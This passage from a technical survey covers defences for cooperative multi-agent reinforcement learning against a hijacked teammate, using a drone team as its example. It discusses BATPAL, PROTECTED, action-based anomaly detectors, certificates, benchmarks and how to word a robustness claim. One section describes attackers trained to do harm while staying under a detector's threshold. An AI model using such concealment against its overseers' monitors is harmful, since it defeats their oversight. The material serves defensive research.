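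If the set contains $K$ policies and falls short of the best possible policy by at most $\delta$ against any attacker, the expected regret per episode over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}+\delta,$$

with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is 20% of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 2% takes 80,000 episodes.

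The defence may also need too many policies. Liu and colleagues prove that in some tasks with only two states and two actions, any set with fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps, leaves a gap of at least a quarter of a point. For 20 steps, that is about a million policies. In their experiments, however, three policies were enough to outperform earlier defences on four simulated robots. With five policies, a walking robot scored 5,803 under the strongest attack, compared with 2,722 for the best earlier defence, and it also scored higher without an attack. For another robot, the scores under the strongest attack were 4,411 and 4,269, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

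Finding the best policy took up to 800 episodes. That may be acceptable for a robot that repeats a low-stakes task, but a drone team could lose many drones in 800 flights. PROTECTED also can't switch policies in the middle of an episode, so it can't respond to a hijacking during the flight in which it happens.

### Sorting attackers by the harm they do

BATPAL, the method of Kazari and Dán, aims to adapt within a single episode. It starts by training an ordinary cooperative team, whose policy $\pi_0$ serves as a fixed reference. Let $V_{\max}$ be this team's return without an attack, and $V_{\min}$ its return when the compromised agent does as much harm as it can. If an attacker with policy $\rho$ reduces the reference team's return to $V^{\pi_0,\rho}$, its severity is

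$$\eta_\rho=\frac{V_{\max}-V^{\pi_0,\rho}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

For 2s3z, the five-agent StarCraft battle from the previous section, Kazari and Dán set $V_{\max}$ to 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ to 4. An attacker that reduces the return to 11 has a severity of 4.3/11.3, or 0.38.

BATPAL divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal levels. Kazari and Dán mostly used four, which puts this attacker in level 2. They prove that a policy with the highest worst-case value against level $k$ has a regret of at most

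$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})}{K}$$

against any attacker in that level, if the agents can see the full state. The table shows the levels and bounds for 2s3z.

| Level | Severity | Return of the reference team | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.25 | 12.5 to 15.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 9.7 to 12.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 6.8 to 9.7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 4.0 to 6.8 | 11.3 |

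With only one level, the bound would be 11.3 for every attacker, however mild. But the smaller bounds are limited evidence for BATPAL, because a team with no defense can satisfy them too. The best possible return against an attacker can't exceed $V_{\max}$, so the undefended reference team's regret is at most $V_{\max}-V^{\pi_0,\rho}$. For the attacker in the example, that is 4.3, which is already below the bound of 5.7. The bound also assumes a separate policy for each level and victim, whereas BATPAL trains a single policy that has to infer both during play. The main evidence for BATPAL is therefore its experimental results.

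### Training one attacker for each level

Within each level, BATPAL looks for the attacker that does the most harm to the team in training, whose policy is $\pi$. Let $l$ and $h$ be the lowest and highest reference returns in that level. The attacker has to solve

$$\min_\rho V^{\pi,\rho}\quad\text{subject to}\quad l\le V^{\pi_0,\rho}\le h.$$

Every attacker therefore plays two sets of simulated battles, one with the current team and one with the reference team. Severity is measured against the reference team, whose policy never changes, so a level 4 attacker must always be one that would severely harm an ordinary team. If severity depended on the current team, a harmful attacker would drop to a milder level as soon as that team learned to handle it.

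To keep each attacker in its level, BATPAL adds a penalty of

$$-\lambda\log\big(V^{\pi_0,\rho}-l\big)-\lambda\log\big(h-V^{\pi_0,\rho}\big),$$

which the attacker also tries to minimise. In StarCraft, $\lambda$ is 0.1. For a level 2 attacker, the penalty is −0.07 at a reference return of 11 but 0.36 at 9.66, just above the lower limit, and it grows without bound as the return approaches the limit. In practice, the estimates are noisy and an attacker can still leave its level. BATPAL then ignores the harm to the current team and moves the attacker's policy back towards the middle of the level. It also uses PPO's clipping, which limits how much a policy can change in one update.

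The team knows neither the victim nor the level. BATPAL therefore uses a belief network like EIR-MAPPO's, which here estimates the level as well as the victim. With five agents and four levels, there are 21 possibilities, including no attack. If $z$ is one of these possibilities, $\Pi_z$ the matching set of attackers and $b(z)$ the current belief, each agent's policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{b(z)}\Big[\min_{\rho\in\Pi_z}V^{\pi,\rho}\Big].$$

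EIR-MAPPO is the special case with one level.

For this to work, attackers at different levels have to behave differently enough for the network to distinguish them. Kazari and Dán prove a lower bound on this difference, but it is small. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the discount factor is 0.99 and two attackers' reference returns differ by 10 points, the bound guarantees an average KL divergence of only 0.005 between their action choices. Observers would need many steps to detect a difference that small. Attackers at the same level can also behave differently. One that does as much harm as it can in one battle out of four and cooperates in the others has an average severity of 0.25, the same as one that does a little harm in every battle.

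The attackers may also be weaker than the worst case. In the experiments, they had the same learning rate as the team, and at most one attacker network was updated per team update. In Gen-Maxmin's training, the attacker's learning rate was five times the team's.

### How well BATPAL did

The table shows the percentage of 2s3z battles won. The earlier defences are the three compared in the previous section, and the last column again shows teams that knew the attacker.

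| Attacker | BATPAL | Best earlier defence | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 (Gen-Maxmin) | 100 |
| BATPAL, level 1 | 66 | 84 (Gen-Maxmin) | 96 |
| BATPAL, level 2 | 55 | 39 (RAP) | 94 |
| BATPAL, level 3 | 60 | 9 (EIR-MAPPO and RAP) | 73 |
| BATPAL, level 4 | 70 | 8 (RAP) | 73 |
| From EIR-MAPPO's training | 38 | 20 (EIR-MAPPO) | 65 |
| From Gen-Maxmin's training | 50 | 64 (Gen-Maxmin) | 69 |
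| From RAP's training | 51 | 58 (RAP) | 64 |
| ACT | 72 | 35 (EIR-MAPPO) | 75 |
| DYN-1 | 52 | 27 (EIR-MAPPO) | 83 |
| DYN-2 | 71 | 74 (RAP) | 90 |

Gen-Maxmin and RAP each did better than BATPAL against the attackers they had trained with. But BATPAL's win rate never fell below 38%, while every earlier defence's fell below 10% against at least one attacker. Against the six attackers it hadn't trained with, BATPAL averaged a 56% win rate, compared with 40% for RAP, the best of the other defences, and 74% for teams that knew the attacker.

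Kazari and Dán describe BATPAL's performance against various unseen attacks as almost free of regret. That fits the result against ACT, where BATPAL came within three percentage points of the team that knew the attacker, but against DYN-1 it was 31 points behind. Across BATPAL's own levels, the gap was 3 points at level 4 but 30 at level 1 and 39 at level 2, which is surprising because the regret bounds are lowest for mild attackers. Mild attackers may be harder to tell from loyal teammates, so the team may not know when to change its behaviour.

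In another StarCraft battle, with eleven marines, BATPAL lost its advantage against the three attackers produced by training other defences. It won 47% of games on average, while RAP won 52%. Against EIR-MAPPO's attacker, BATPAL won 29% and EIR-MAPPO won 51%.

Kazari and Dán also changed parts of BATPAL to see which ones mattered. The table gives the win rates on 2s3z.

| Version | No attack | ACT | DYN-1 | Gen-Maxmin's attacker |
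|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98 | 72 | 52 | 50 |
| No belief | 96 | 33 | 30 | 36 |
| True victim and level given | 100 | 34 | 42 | 39 |
| No PPO clipping for attackers | 96 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Four fixed attackers | 94 | 42 | 14 | 19 |

Giving the team the correct labels made it less robust against these unfamiliar attackers. Kazari and Dán explain that the level describes how much harm an attacker does but not how. A team that trains with correct labels may learn one response to "drone 4, level 3", which fails when another level 3 attacker behaves differently. An uncertain belief can spread over several levels, so the team may learn to rely less on any one label. Results were mixed in the task where three agents spread out, and the correct labels improved the score against DYN-1 from 0.67 to 0.78.

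The last row of the table shows results for a team trained against four fixed attackers, each with a different balance between doing harm and behaving normally. This team did worse than the full BATPAL method in every test, including those in the spreading task, so diversity alone was not enough. But BATPAL's attackers also keep learning, so they can respond when the team improves, which fixed attackers can't do. Because the experiment changes both the learning and the sorting, it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from sorting attackers by severity. A more direct comparison would use a population of attackers that kept learning but weren't sorted. RAP comes close to that, but Kazari and Dán adapted it from a single-agent method that had no belief network.

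On 2s3z, BATPAL's win rate against ACT rose from 16% with three levels to 72% with four and 79% with five. With three, it would have done worse than all the earlier defences. In the ten-agent battle, the number of levels made almost no difference. A designer would therefore have to try several values, and each added level requires another attacker network. Training on 2s3z with four levels took 2.8 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 times for the earlier defences.

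### Noticing that a teammate behaves abnormally

Severity measures harm only by the team's return. An attacker that causes many near misses while the drones photograph the usual number of blocks has a severity of zero and belongs to none of BATPAL's hostile levels. A detector that monitors actions instead of rewards might still flag it.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), designed one for agents that choose from a list of actions. After the team has finished training, each agent trains a recurrent network to predict what each teammate will do next. If $p_l(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ at step $l$, and $a_l$ is the action the teammate actually takes, the normality score over the last $w$ steps is

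$$c_t=\frac1w\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t}\log\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)}.$$

The agent raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Dividing by the highest probability keeps the detector from flagging a teammate for an unlikely action when every action was hard to predict.

Suppose drone 2 predicts that drone 4 will hold its height with probability 0.6, climb with probability 0.3 and descend with probability 0.1. Holding scores 0, climbing −0.69 and descending −1.79, so a loyal drone averages about −0.39. If drone 4 holds three times and descends twice, its average over five steps is −0.72, which would trigger an alarm set at −0.6.

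Kazari and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked episode as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.979 in all four environments when attackers controlled the victim's actions. With false observations, it was at least 0.96 in three environments and 0.873 in the fourth, a foraging task.

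A detector with a high AUC can still raise frequent false alarms in a team, because every drone watches every other. Five drones form 20 observer-target pairs. If each pair raised a false alarm on 1% of flights, independently of the others, 18% of flights would have at least one.

Headings and speeds have no short list of possible values. Dividing each of six motor controls into ten steps would already give a million actions. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore predict a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The score for a single action $a$ becomes

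$$z=-\tfrac12(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

If the prediction is right and an action consists of $d$ numbers, $z$ has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$ in every situation. For a drone that chooses a heading and a speed, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 1. If heading and speed are uncorrelated, a heading two standard deviations from its predicted value and a speed one standard deviation from its predicted value give a $z$ of −2.5.

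One such score is weak evidence, so the detector uses a CUSUM test, which adds up deviations from the mean. If an attack lowers the average score by half a point, the deviations add up to about −50 over 100 steps, while independent random variation typically adds only about 10 in either direction. The test also checks for scores that are too high. A drone that always does what its teammates predict scores 0 at every step, which is suspicious because a loyal drone varies more. Kazari and colleagues report an AUC above 0.95 against the most harmful attacks in all four environments, better than a version that discretized the actions.

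### Harm against concealment

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to stay above its threshold. To find out how much harm is then still possible, Kazari and colleagues trained attackers with the reward

$$-R_t+\sum_i\lambda_i z^i_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $z^i_t$ is the score that agent $i$ gives the victim's latest action, and $\lambda_i$ sets the importance of looking normal to agent $i$. Suppose that only drone 2 is watching, and that descending would cost the team 2 points more than holding. Descending has a score of −1.79, so with $\lambda=1$ the attacker gains 0.21 by descending. With $\lambda=2$ it would lose 1.58, so it holds its height and does no harm.

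ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2 come from this approach. The more weight these attackers put on looking normal, the more battles the undefended 2s3z team won, from none against ACT to 38% against DYN-2. More harmful attackers therefore tend to behave more abnormally, so a detector is useful alongside a robust policy. The detector can expose severe attackers so that an operator can remove the drone, while the policy limits the damage until then and the damage from attackers that go unnoticed. Attackers that look more normal can still do harm, since even DYN-2 cut the win rate by more than half. BATPAL also trailed the teams that knew the attacker by the most at the two mildest attack levels, where a detector is likely to help least.

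The trade-off does not always hold, because the score averages over many steps. A drone might turn into its neighbour once, an action to which the detector assigns a probability 150 times lower than the usual action's. That turn lowers a 50-step average by only 0.1, but it may still cause a collision.

Combining the two defences could also cause false alarms. The predictors learn how loyal agents behave in normal conditions, but agents trained with BATPAL change their behaviour when they suspect an attack. Drone 2 might then flag drone 3 for avoiding the hijacked drone 4. The designer could reduce this risk by including simulated attacks in the predictors' training data.

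### One victim, one type and a chosen prior

BATPAL's main version assumes a single compromised agent. Kazari and Dán cover several by treating them as one large agent with a joint action. If three of ten agents are hostile, there are 120 possible groups and, with four levels for each group, 480 hostile types. A team trained for this case won 32% of battles when ACT controlled two agents, compared with 24% for RAP. The detectors extend to several compromised agents more easily because they check each teammate separately, but their predictions also depend on the observer being loyal, and a hijacked drone could report a loyal one as hostile.

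BATPAL also assumes that the victim and the attacker's type stay the same for the whole episode. If a hijacker releases drone 4 halfway through a flight and takes over drone 1, the belief network must handle a change it was not trained on. PROTECTED allows the attacker to change between episodes, and it outperformed fixed policies when Liu and colleagues switched a strong attack on and off. However, its guarantee compares the agent only with the best single policy for the whole period.

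The designer also has to choose a prior over types. Kazari and Dán used a uniform one. If it gives equal weight to each of the 21 possibilities on 2s3z, "no attack" has a probability of less than 5% in training. Losing one point when there is no attack then lowers the training objective by only about 0.05 points, but a team that is attacked on 1% of its flights would lose 0.99 points per flight on average. On 2s3z this did no visible damage, since BATPAL won 98% of battles without an attack and ordinary MAPPO won 96%. In a task where caution reduces performance more, the designer would need a better estimate of how often attacks happen.

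## What can a robustness test prove?

A robustness test runs a finished policy against some attackers and records the returns. If $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$ are the attackers in the test, all from the uncertainty set, then

$$W(\pi)\le\min_i J(\pi,\nu_i).$$

The worst-case value can't be higher than the lowest average return in the test, but it can be much lower. If the most harmful of ten attackers holds the drone team to an average of 62 points, the test refutes a claim that the team always averages at least 70. It doesn't prove that the team always averages at least 60, because an eleventh attacker might hold it to 15.

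Each return is also only an estimate. If a team flies 50 times against one attacker without a collision, its true collision rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 flights without a collision. More flights improve the estimate for this attacker but provide no information about untested attackers.

### What a harder search adds

The worst-case attacker responds to the team's fixed policy, so the designer should freeze the finished policy and train new attackers against it. An attacker left over from training may exploit a weakness that the defence has since removed. Gleave and colleagues, for example, retrained runners that usually beat the old blocker but did no better against new ones.

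How well a test searches for attacks also matters. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AdapAM, an attack that learns which agent to mislead at each step without access to the team's networks. The table shows the percentage of games won by teams trained with ROMANCE, the defence that uses a varied group of attackers. The older attack by Lin and colleagues always misleads the same agent, while MASafe perturbs the observations of all agents.

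| Team | No attack | Lin | AdapAM | MASafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, nine mixed units | 91 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| StarCraft, eight marines | 94 | 37 | 0 | 10 |
| StarCraft, 24 mixed units | 90 | 38 | 24 | 21 |
| StarCraft, 27 marines | 84 | 45 | 29 | 25 |
| Football, counterattack | 91 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Football, three against one | 98 | 23 | 0 | 10 |

With eight marines, an undefended team won 32% of its games against the older attack, so a designer who used only that attack would conclude that ROMANCE helps a little. Under AdapAM, both the undefended team and the ROMANCE team lost every game. MASafe did more harm than AdapAM to the two largest defended teams, although Chen, Wang and colleagues write that AdapAM had the stronger effect on defended teams in all cases. A test should therefore include several kinds of attack and report the lowest result.

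The attacks in the table could interfere at every step, which is more attacks than ROMANCE prepares a team for. The researchers also tried attacking only 15% to 50% of steps, but reported those results only for teams without a defence.

Detectors also need to be tested against new attackers. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the action-based detector of Kazari, Shereen and Dán on undefended teams. With 27 marines, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 0.91 against MASafe but only 0.36 against AdapAM.

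### Two games with the same flight log

Even if a team has made 1,000 real flights with a hijacked member and never lost a point, that record can be worthless as evidence that its policy is secure. Sun and Wang prove this for their insider model, in which the team sees the reward but not the actions that the compromised agent substitutes.

The proof uses two one-step games. An example with two drones illustrates them. In both games, drone A passes a tower on the north or south side, while drone B, which has been hijacked, can either keep clear or obstruct. Obstruction ruins the southern route in one game and the northern route in the other.

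| | B keeps clear, either game | B obstructs, north is safe | B obstructs, south is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flies north | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A flies south | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose B always keeps clear. A then earns 1 on every flight in both games, so the records are identical and no learner can tell which game it is playing. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the learner sends A north in episode $k$. The learner's worst-case value is $q_k$ if north is safe and $1-q_k$ if south is safe. The best possible value is 1 in both games, so the security regrets for that episode are $1-q_k$ and $q_k$, which add up to 1.

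Over $K$ episodes, the two regrets add up to $K$, so the expected regret is at least $K/2$ in one of the games. After 1,000 perfect flights, the expected regret in that game is at least 500. The result holds for every learning algorithm, including one that knows B is hijacked. More computing power doesn't help, because the record doesn't contain the missing information.

The theorem still allows for learning to be secure against some powerful attackers. If B had obstructed whenever doing so caused harm, A would soon have found the safe route. The problem arises because the attacker that produced the data did less harm than it could have.

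### The response gap

Sun and Wang measure this difference with the response gap. Let $v^*$ be the highest worst-case value that any policy can achieve, and $m_k$ the expected return against what the attacker actually does in episode $k$. Adding and subtracting $m_k$ gives

$$\sum_k\big(v^*-W(\pi_k)\big)=\sum_k\big(v^*-m_k\big)+\underbrace{\sum_k\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big)}_{D_K}.$$

The left-hand side is the security regret. The first sum on the right is the return regret, and $D_K$ is the response gap. The gap is never negative, because no attack can do more harm than the worst one.

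In the Rely/Guard game, $v^*$ is 4 because Guarding guarantees 4 points. If A Relies and a hijacked B happens to help, the team earns 10, although the worst-case value of Relying is 0. The return regret is −6, the response gap is 10 and the security regret is 4. A designer who looked only at returns would think the team was doing better than it would under the safest policy.

Sun and Wang also prove a positive result for a learning algorithm of their own:

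$$\mathbb{E}[\text{security regret}]\le\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}\big(H^2S\sqrt{AK}\big)+\mathbb{E}[D_K].$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions, and $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. If the attacker always chooses the most damaging attack, $D_K$ is zero and the average regret per episode approaches zero. If each attack falls short of the most damaging one by up to half a point, the bound allows the average regret to stay at half a point.

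The explicit constants in the proof are so large that, for a one-step game with one state and four joint actions, the bound improves on the obvious limit of one point per episode only after about five million episodes. For five drones with ten actions each, the main term is 158 times as large.

The result also assumes that the algorithm can solve an optimisation problem almost exactly before every episode, which it must do to choose a probability distribution over policies. Sun and Wang don't establish that this can be done in polynomial time. The bound therefore describes how much data a team would need, but doesn't show that a computer could process the data in a reasonable time.

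### What a simulator can and can't settle

In a simulator, the designer chooses what the attacker does. Two simulated flights with B obstructing, one on each route, would show which side of the tower is safe. In larger tasks, the designer can train an attacker against each new version of the policy, which should narrow the response gap. This fits Sun and Wang's remark that near-worst-case attacks may remove the obstacle.

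But the designer can't measure how close a trained attacker comes to the worst case without knowing the worst-case value. After its nine rounds of training, KataGo looked safe against one new attacker but not against a stronger one.

The simulator also has to model correctly what happens when B obstructs. If engineers built it from flight logs in which B always kept clear, they couldn't determine from the logs which of the two games to simulate. They would need other evidence, such as a model of the airflow around the tower or trials in which a test drone obstructs on purpose.

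### Tests and certificates

A certificate gives a lower bound on the team's worst-case value, and a test gives an upper bound. If a certificate guarantees 20 points and the best attack found holds the team to 62, the worst-case value lies between 20 and 62. A stronger attack or a better proof may narrow that range.

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends randomised smoothing to teams by calculating a certified radius for each agent at each step. A tree search then finds a lower bound on the team's total reward under perturbations of a given size.

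These radii are statistical because the designer can try only a finite number of noisy copies of each observation. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the usual solution of replacing the unknown frequencies with confidence limits. Errors can still accumulate. Five drones flying 100 steps need 500 certificates, and if each has a 1% chance of error, about five could be wrong.

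A stricter confidence level fixes this and reduces the certified radius only slightly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and all 1,000 noisy copies lead to the same action. The radius is 0.26 if each certificate may be wrong 1% of the time, and 0.23 if the chance of any error among the 500 certificates has to stay below 1%. The computation is a bigger problem, since certifying a single flight takes 500,000 runs of the policy network.

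Smoothing can also make the team worse at its task, which is why Ahmed deployed a policy without a certificate.

| | Test with trained attackers | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the worst-case value | From above | From below |
| Attackers covered | Those the search finds | All within a stated limit |
| Kinds of interference | Anything the simulator can represent | Mostly small perturbations or a few false messages |
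| Main cost | Training many attackers | Extra computation and often lower ordinary performance |
| Usual weakness | Misses a more harmful attacker | The bound is too low, or the attacker exceeds the limit |

A certificate for the average return may also miss rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead certifies an exponential utility, which gives bad outcomes more weight. A common version is $-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G}]$, where $G$ is the return of one flight and $\beta$ sets the aversion to risk. If a team earns 100 points on 99% of flights and nothing on the rest, its average return is 99, but its utility with $\beta=0.1$ is 46.

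If a hijacked drone may fly anywhere, the designer can calculate the exact worst-case value only when the model is known and small, so designers of larger drone teams have to rely mostly on tests.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark tests every method on the same tasks and disturbances, so their results are comparable. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest for reinforcement learning, with 17 robust algorithms, six standard ones and 273 configurations of disturbances. All of its tasks involve a single agent. The researchers train each policy, freeze it and run it on a fixed grid of conditions, using five training runs and 20 episodes per condition.

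In the main comparison, which used 220 of the configurations, robust methods scored 10.3 points more than standard ones under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 points more under the strongest. Methods didn't reliably do best against the disturbance they were designed for. One method trained against false observations also scored highest when the disturbance affected actions. In tests that combined several disturbances, performance fell below half its normal level and was worse than under any of them alone, so passing separate tests for wind, sensor noise and delay doesn't show that a policy can handle all three at once.

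RobustRLlib measures robustness to deliberate attackers much less thoroughly. Only 8 of the 220 configurations are labelled adversarial, and those follow fixed rules, such as pushing against the action the policy has just chosen. Another set of tests includes a search for the false observation that changes the policy's current action most. That search adapts to the policy but doesn't plan ahead, so it could change many actions without doing much harm. The benchmark doesn't train a new attacker against each finished policy.

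Its main scores are also averages over many conditions. A policy that scores 90 under 19 disturbances and 0 under the twentieth averages 85.5, although its worst-case value is at most 0. Return can also hide other failures. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, two methods both succeeded on 99.6% of attempts, but one kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

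For teams, the study by Li, Mao and colleagues comes closer to a test of worst-case robustness, because its 13 types of interference include trained attackers. It still covers only the access points, budgets and tasks the researchers chose. Rankings in any benchmark may also reflect how carefully researchers tuned each method.

### A robustness claim for the drone team

A designer makes a sound claim by stating what they tested and how hard they searched for attacks. Below is an example for the five drones photographing a flooded town, with all details invented.

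| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | One frozen version of the policies, in a simulator with wind of up to 10 metres per second |
| Attacker | Controls one drone from take-off to landing, has copies of all the policy networks and sees the true state, but not the other drones' current random choices |
| Budget | Any manoeuvre the drone can physically perform, at every step |
| Standard of safety | Against each attacker found, an average of at least 60 points and collisions on fewer than 1% of flights |
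| Search effort | 40 new attackers, eight per drone, each trained for 20 million steps; half try to lower the return and half try to cause collisions |
| Check on the search | The same search held an undefended team to 12 points |
| Result | 88 points without an attack and 63 against the attacker that lowered the return most; 4 collisions in 1,000 flights against the attacker that caused the most |
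| Untested cases | Two hijacked drones, false messages from outside the team, corrupted training data, stronger wind, attackers with other aims, and real flights |

The check on the undefended team matters because a search that can't harm a team without a defence provides no evidence that the defence works. The designer should also report whether the attackers were still improving when training stopped. If they were, a longer search would probably have found a lower return.

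The lowest of 40 noisy averages is low partly by chance, so after choosing the most harmful attackers, the designer should run them again on new flights and take the final figures from those. Four collisions in 1,000 new flights give a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.9%, which meets the standard for that attacker.

The designer can then write: "We trained 40 attackers against this version of the team, and none held it below 60 points or caused collisions on 1% of flights." The test does not guarantee that the team will score 60 points against any hijacked drone. The claim also doesn't cover retrained policies, since the attackers were trained against the old ones.
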